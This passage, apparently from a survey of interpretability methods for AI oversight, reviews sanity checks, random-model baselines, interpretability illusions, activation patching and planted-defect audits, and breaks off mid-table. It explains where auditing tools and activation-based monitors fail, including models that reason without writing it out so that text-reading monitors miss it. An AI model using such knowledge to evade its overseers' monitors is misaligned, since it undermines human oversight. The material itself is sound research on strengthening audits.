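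The original experiments also show the danger of choosing tools by appearance. Yona and Greenfeld remark that Guided Backpropagation produces more attractive maps than the plain gradient. But unlike the gradient's, its maps of ordinary photographs stayed the same when the network lost everything it had learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. They compared this ranking with an intervention test that replaced the 30 regions a map scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the intervention test, although all three had done better than it in the randomisation ranking.

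One reason is that two maps of independent random noise get nearly the best possible result, even though neither contains any information about the network. SSIM depends on how closely corresponding patches of the two maps vary together, and patches of independent noise hardly do. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

The other reason is that randomising a network from the top leaves part of it working. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random upper layers cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to stay influential. A result that Binder and colleagues prove for single units implies, for example, that if one group of inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker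 group the larger positive effect at most about 3% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether randomisation changes a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. Developers who selected methods for the largest change would favour noisy ones. Controls too can therefore distort the selection of tools if people use them as a score to maximise.

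### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers face a similar problem with the written labels of SAE features, which can score well even when the language model has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the internal activity of open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions. The first had the weights from before training, the second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was like the second but kept the trained word vectors. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

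They scored the SAEs with a task called fuzzing, which takes less compute than predicting a feature's exact activity and gives correlated results. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE. It then received the label and passages with certain words marked by special characters, and had to identify the correctly marked passages, meaning those where the feature was active on the marked words. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

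In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activity of both versions roughly equally well. The gap in scores was wider in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low.

The labels for the random models may be accurate. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one word. But a label such as "active on the word 'serendipitous'" describes the text, not anything the network has learned. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If word vectors are sparse combinations of underlying features, x = Dz + noise, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + noise, which contains the same sparse features z in new directions.

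Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activity. This entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and rises as the activity spreads. In trained models it increased in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not grow in this way. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so a high value can indicate either abstraction or noise. Heap and colleagues present it as a preliminary measure. They also stress that SAEs may well find more in trained models than in random ones, and that only the average scores fail to show it.

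Researchers can also remove the explanation and leave the model unchanged. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested a rule that ignores the explanation and uses structural shortcuts in the test data. On 500 random features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. A small scorer trained without explanations reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. A high score may therefore depend little on the explanation, although one preregistered test did not show that such a shortcut changed how features ranked. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance in these scores, which makes small differences between SAEs harder to interpret.

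Some measures do pass the control. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activity on two sets of annotated images. One existing measure, CKNNA, gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Only the paper's own matching measures and one called TAPAScore clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls. Like the earlier tests on specified concepts, however, measures based on annotations give an SAE no credit for a concept that wasn't annotated.

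### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction. They built three baselines. The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. The second let the directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder.

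In the interpretability test, a language model labelled 200 features and used each label to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. The probing test measured classification accuracy using only the feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews. The editing test measured whether replacing feature values could change one fact while preserving others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

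These figures don't come from one baseline that matched the trained SAE at everything. For one SAE design on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

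Across all models and designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. So training improves SAEs, but often by so little that a good score alone can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

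The baselines are also only partly random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a newly learned direction, and the encoder is trained without restriction. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces that component to about 0.31. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so much of the performance remained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of features is enough to explain good probing results, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

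### Features that the scores don't miss

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could compare the features SAEs found with the true ones. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of activity. In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

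All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% but BatchTopK found only three out of 3,200, so rarity can't be the only cause of failure.

An SAE can omit so many features and still achieve good reconstruction because some features are active far more often than others. In the realistic version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. If the most common feature and the rarest are equally strong when active, ignoring the most common adds about 20,000 times as much reconstruction error as ignoring the rarest. Training therefore does little to make an SAE represent rare features.

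This matters for surprising findings because people are likely to notice common behaviour without special tools. Developers will probably notice in ordinary testing if a model does something odd in one reply out of 16, but they may never see a habit that appears once in 300,000 replies, so they depend more on an oversight tool to find it. Not all surprising findings are rare, since the hospital's tag could be on every X-ray, but an SAE that omits rare features will be least useful for finding the behaviour that ordinary testing tends to miss.

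The usual scores do little to reveal that an SAE has missed features. An interpretability score averages over only the features the SAE contains, so a missing feature can't lower it. An SAE that recovered 8% of the true features would get a perfect score if those features were labelled perfectly.

Features occur independently in this artificial data, but they may not in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues also used a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered them best. But this advantage did not carry over to real language models, where partly random versions of TopK were still competitive. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each measure.

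### Dead salmons and tests against null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

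- Estimation error: the result varies with the data sample, random seed or settings, or researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers show that they can read a concept from a network's activity and conclude that the network computes it.

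The paper proposes a statistical test against null models. Researchers choose a measure of how well an explanation fits, apply the whole method to the real model, and repeat it on B randomised versions. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The test can therefore require little compute, particularly for methods that need no retraining.

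The paper applied this control to probes, simple classifiers meant to read information from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, although later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of this information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

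A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the locations of places from their names. This time the null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later processing. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random processing reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model did significantly better than that. The meaning of such a result depends on the choice of null model. Because these null models kept the trained word vectors, the result shows that the trained layers preserve or add spatial information, but not that all of the information originated in those layers.

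*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. A map of the engineer's classifier could highlight the knee joint when the weights are trained and show noise when they are random. It would pass this test even if the classifier relied on the tag, in which case the map would be unfaithful. The result also depends on the measure. If researchers measured agreement with a radiologist's outline, the map would beat the null models because it matched expectations, and a faithful map of the tag might fail.

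Passing also doesn't show which of several explanations is right. In the paper's example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit reproduces every output when the other is switched off. A researcher could therefore conclude that only A matters or that only B matters, and either explanation could easily beat a random network. To tell them apart, the researcher has to set A to 1 while X is 0. The output changes to 1, which refutes the claim that only B matters, and the same experiment on B refutes the claim that only A matters.

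## Convincing explanations that fail on new data or under intervention

An explanation can beat a randomised control and still be wrong about the trained network. In several well-known cases, a tool produced a clear account of what part of a language model did, but a further test, using either new text or a different change to the model's internal activity, contradicted it. Researchers call these interpretability illusions, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as explanations that look valid but don't reflect the model's computation.

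### One neuron with three meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described events such as a wartime air battle. In novels, they described people taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who used only one of these collections would have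 found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues read sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), and some contained sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

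| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest score on a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The samples were small (25 to 33 sets of each kind), but the gap between the top sentences and the random ones was large. The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they were not stable for a given neuron, which had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern is not evidence that BERT encodes a concept in that particular neuron.

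A similar mistake is possible in geography. The northernmost towns in France are near the North Sea, while those in Italy are in the Alps. A person who looked only at the ten northernmost towns in France might conclude that "north" means "seaside". Those towns are all near the sea because they are close to each other, not because towns get steadily closer to the sea towards the north.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT represents the four collections of sentences in such different regions that a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences that activate a neuron most often come from one cluster and share a topic. Neurons the readers found meaningful scored 0.026 on a measure of this clustering, compared with 0.010 for the others. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences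 accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

The readers contributed to the problem too. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some directions had a more stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. In any one collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs passed, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, although chance would produce almost none. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

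### Newer evidence that neurons are readable

The BERT result was one reason researchers turned from individual neurons to learned features such as those of SAEs. Work from late 2026 on neurons in a model's MLP layers, which are blocks of hidden units between the attention layers, suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata examines the open language model Qwen3-32B, treating a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calling each a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related things, and the remaining 2–4% are unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, even by its most generous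 measure.

Better tools account for part of the difference. One neuron responds to the Titanic but also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this sensible history will call the uses related. But people are good at finding connections, as the BERT readers showed when they saw patterns in random sentences. A useful control would be to have people judge how related a group of uses is without knowing whether the uses came from one neuron or from different ones. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the exact number depends on thresholds,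 including how much weak activity to count.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

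This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one job. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when the prompt is about either the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its top examples would look unrelated, even though it adds the same word in each. The automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Someone would have missed what the neuron does whether they rejected it as incoherent or accepted that description.

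Performance on new text is better evidence for an interpretation than how sensible it sounds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used such interpretations to choose neurons for detecting harmful text, based on what activated each neuron and what it contributed. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

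In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also call neurons sparse, as well as concisely describable and predictable. In one model, they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

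In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) extended this test to 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow. Most neurons may still have one main job, but this result limits how much that would simplify an audit.

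The new findings don't overturn the BERT experiment. Its "neurons" were the numbers in BERT's final sentence vector, not hidden units in an MLP layer, and its result was a caution against relying on top examples from one source. The newer work weakens the broader conclusion many people drew from the experiment, that studying individual neurons is hopeless.

### Switching on a dormant pathway

Interventions avoid some of these problems because they test whether changing a model's activity changes its answer. Activation patching is one widely used method. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers store the activity of one component during the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component seems to carry information about the landmark's location.

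A component can contain thousands of numbers, so researchers often want to patch only the part that represents one concept. They choose a direction v of length 1 and replace the activity along it:

patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h is the current activity and h′ is the stored activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

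Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Unit 1 contains the input but is disconnected, because the output ignores it. Unit 2 is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Unit 3 carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activity from x = 5, which is (5, 0, 5):

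| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All of units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The stored activity has the value 5/√2 along v and the current activity has 1/√2. Multiplying the difference, 4/√2, by v adds 2 to both unit 1 and unit 2. Unit 2 now contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output, and unit 3 still contributes 1. The patch gets its information about the input from unit 1 and changes the output through unit 2. A researcher who saw only that the output changed from 1 to 5 would probably conclude that the network stores x along v, even though patching both units in full leaves the output unchanged.

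Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can identify which of two people receives something. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

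They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it makes the model behave as if the names had swapped positions. They ran it on the layer 8 MLP and on the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone on average.

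| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream gave similar results under all three patches. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect didn't require the layer to have learned anything about names.

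The same problem may affect methods for editing facts. Other researchers had found that they could change a fact by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits in layers 20 to 35 of the larger GPT-2 XL with a change along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the change had almost no effect. So a successful edit isn't good evidence that the layer stored the fact.

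### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search (DAS), reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, which a good tool should be able to find.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also rejects the obvious explanation of the small network. Unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part too, because raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would count as an illusion by this test.

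The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at a length of about 0.45. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, and unit 3 passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because in a network with one output, removing the disconnected part leaves every direction pointing the same way. The test can't separate the two explanations in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the objection. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

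Wu and colleagues also doubt that DAS found anything in GPT-2's MLP. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They point out that a log-odds measure can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, that counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

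The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only return the stored answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. This problem doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

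The two groups agree on much of the evidence but disagree about what would make an explanation false. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true explanation. The MLP might contain two signals about position that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly, probably in many layers. They also concede that the distinction between misleading and faithful directions is artificial in the small network, since a different choice of coordinates would make the misleading direction the faithful one.

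The result with random weights is the best reason to agree with Makelov and colleagues about GPT-2's MLP. Auditors can also avoid much of the dispute by stating which claim they are testing. A patch along one direction shows that the direction *can* control the answer. Auditors need further evidence, such as the effect of patching the whole component, to claim that the model normally uses that direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways could produce the same behaviour.

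### Descriptions that a language model could have guessed

Tools that turn activity into text can create a similar false impression. A language model writes the description, so it can fill in details that usually go together. In the example from the first section, it made this kind of error when its description of a dynasty included a king who hadn't been mentioned. A correct guess would be harder to notice, because it would look like a successful reading of the model's activity.

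A test can separate the two by giving another language model only the prompt and asking it the same questions. Suppose people can answer 85% of questions about a model's state from a tool's descriptions. If the language model that sees only the prompt gets 83% right, the tool has added very little, but if it gets 40% right, the tool's descriptions probably contain information from the activity. The most useful questions are ones the prompt doesn't answer, such as whether someone trained a secret into the model. Auditing games, covered in a later section, provide such questions.

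In the couplet experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a language model might have guessed the planned rhyme, "rabbit", from the words so far. Their intervention is better evidence, because rewriting the description to be about a mouse often changed Claude's rhyme, which a guess from the prompt couldn't do. The tool can therefore find directions that affect the rhyme. But the small network above shows why this doesn't fully establish that Claude was using the same direction before the change. Researchers could compare the result with the effect of patching in the whole activity from a couplet that actually ends in "mouse".

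*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Anthropic's own assessment from December 2026. The company's interpretability team finds it feasible to translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that do this. The team still considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey explains that they are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it does. A tool that mostly repeats what the text suggests would fail in these cases. High scores on questions that can be answered from the prompt alone are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work.

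### Stopping when the story makes sense

In each of these cases, the first result was real. The top sentences did share a topic, and the patch did change the model's preference. But it would be a mistake to stop testing because the result fits a sensible story. Leavitt and Morcos identify assumptions that make this mistake easy when studying neurons: that a vivid example represents everything the neuron does, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it is typical of the network.

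Even a surprising explanation can convince people and then fail. Cammarata describes an example from 2019 research with Chris Olah, in which a car detector in an image network seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. This strange idea explained why so many neurons looked incoherent, and it helped persuade much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

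People usually test a result more when it looks odd, so they are more likely to miss errors in results that look sensible. Suppose a tool produces 60 explanations that look sensible and 40 that look odd, and half of each group are false. A further test catches 80% of false explanations but also rejects 10% of true ones. If researchers test only the odd explanations, 18 true and 4 false ones remain, so 18% of them are false. All 60 sensible ones remain, and half are false. The odd explanations that passed the test are much more reliable, although most readers would trust the sensible ones more.

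If the researchers tested both groups, the error rate would be 18% in each. Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to check several datasets is easy to follow, but researchers need to apply it to labels that already look right. They are more likely to do this if they choose the further test before they see the tool's output.

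## Planted defects in image classifiers, known and unknown to the user

Researchers who plant a defect in a model know the right answer before they run an oversight tool. They can then test separately whether the tool confirms a suspicion, such as that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, and whether it reveals the defect to someone who doesn't suspect it. Earlier studies had reported that explanations could expose a classifier's shortcuts, but the researchers often already knew or suspected the shortcut. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran the two tests separately, using the tagged X-rays described in the first section. Researchers later used auditing games to make the same distinction with language models.

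### Three planted signals

The researchers planted three signals in classifiers of bone age, knee arthritis and dog breed: the tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, which is much harder to notice. They tied each signal to a single answer.

The test described in the first section, which measures how often adding the signal changes a model's answer, gives each model a spurious score. For the tag and the answer "pre-puberty", it is

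P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag | answer was something else without it).

A model that switches its prediction on 180 of 200 such X-rays scores 0.90, which is high enough to count as defective. The score depends only on the model's behaviour, so it is independent of the explanations under test.

Adebayo and colleagues then defined three measures, each of which compares two explanations:

- Known signal: the similarity between a defective model's explanation of an image *with* the signal and a picture that marks only the signal. A good tool scores high.
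- Unknown signal: the similarity between a defective model's and a normal model's explanations of the same image *without* the signal. A good tool scores low, because a difference could warn the user.
- False alarm: the similarity between a normal model's and a defective model's explanations of the same image *with* the signal. A good tool scores low, because only one of the models uses the signal.

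For attribution maps, they measured similarity with SSIM, the measure of visual structure from the randomisation experiments. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They also compared the normal model's map with the picture that marks only the signal. The results for hand X-rays were:

| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Normal model's map compared with the tag alone | Blur, known |
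|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it and the model relied on it. None marked the blur well, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

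The maps of normal models also resembled the picture of the tag, with SSIM scores of 0.46 to 0.61, although these models ignored the tag. On dog photographs, the gradient map of a normal model matched the tag picture slightly better than that of a defective model (0.76 versus 0.71). SSIM also counts areas where both pictures are blank, so these scores may exaggerate how clearly the tag stood out. Even so, defective and normal models had similar scores, so a highlighted tag would be weak evidence that the engineer's classifier relied on it.

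Guided Backpropagation had the best score for a known tag and the worst scores for an unknown tag and for false alarms. A developer who tested tools only on signals the user already knew about would therefore choose the tool least likely to warn someone who didn't already suspect a problem.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe, but the scores alone don't fully establish this. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own scale, so the defective and normal models' maps did differ on ordinary images. That difference would be a warning only if two normal models' maps were usually more similar than this, and gradient maps are noisy enough that they might not be. The engineer also has no normal classifier to compare theirs with.

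### Concepts and training examples

The concept test, TCAV, needs example images of each concept, so a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. For each concept, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the model's internal activity on images of that concept from its activity on other images. The classifier gives a direction in the activity, and TCAV measures how a small step in that direction would affect the model's score for an answer.

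When the researchers included the planted signals among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When they used only the medical concepts, the scores for the defective and normal models showed no statistically significant difference. A user who read those scores would have had no obvious reason to suspect a tag, although the test doesn't prove that the scores were the same.

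A method called ACE is meant to work without a list of concepts. It cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Training-point ranking produced a more misleading result. If the test image contained the signal, a defective model's most influential training images contained it more often, which could expose the defect to someone looking for it. But the researchers also used an existing quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class. This share rose when the model was defective, although people would take a high share as a good sign because they would expect a sound model to learn about young hands from other young hands. A likely reason for the rise is that every tagged training image belonged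 to the same class, so a model that grouped images by their tags also grouped them by class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure could give "illusory confidence" in a defective model.

### The study with 200 people

Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 participants. They randomly assigned each person to one of two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

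| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Defective model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the defective model, giving it a median rating of 2. No other group's median fell below the middle of the scale. This matches the measurements, in which TCAV worked when the right concept was on the list of concepts.

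The explanations may have helped the uninformed group a little. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the defective model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Training-point ranking made people less confident in both models, which didn't help them tell the two apart. But one-point differences are hard to interpret, because people who knew about the signals but saw no explanation rated the defective model one point higher than the normal one.

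Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experienced auditors might have done better. But a median of 3 would probably not stop a hospital from using a classifier, and participants who had been warned did little better with SmoothGrad than those who hadn't.

### Comparing a model with normal ones

The unknown-signal measure did not include a baseline for how much normal models differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) included one in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 normal copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds, and compared these with 24 defective versions. All the models classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes.

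Their anomaly score for an explanation is

A = (average distance from the normal models' explanations) / (average distance between the normal models' explanations).

The distance between two maps was measured with a network whose ratings of how different two images look agree well with people's. Suppose three normal models' maps of one photograph are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 apart, an average of 0.20. If a suspect model's map is 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 away from them, an average of 0.30, its score is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. If the suspect's distances were instead 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21, its score would be 1.0 and it would look normal.

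Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 random photographs. They counted a model as detected if its average was higher than every normal model's. They tested four attribution methods and Caricatures, which generates a new image to show what a layer of the network responds to in a photograph. The table shows how many models each method detected.

| What was wrong | Models | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | GradCAM | Guided GradCAM | Caricatures |
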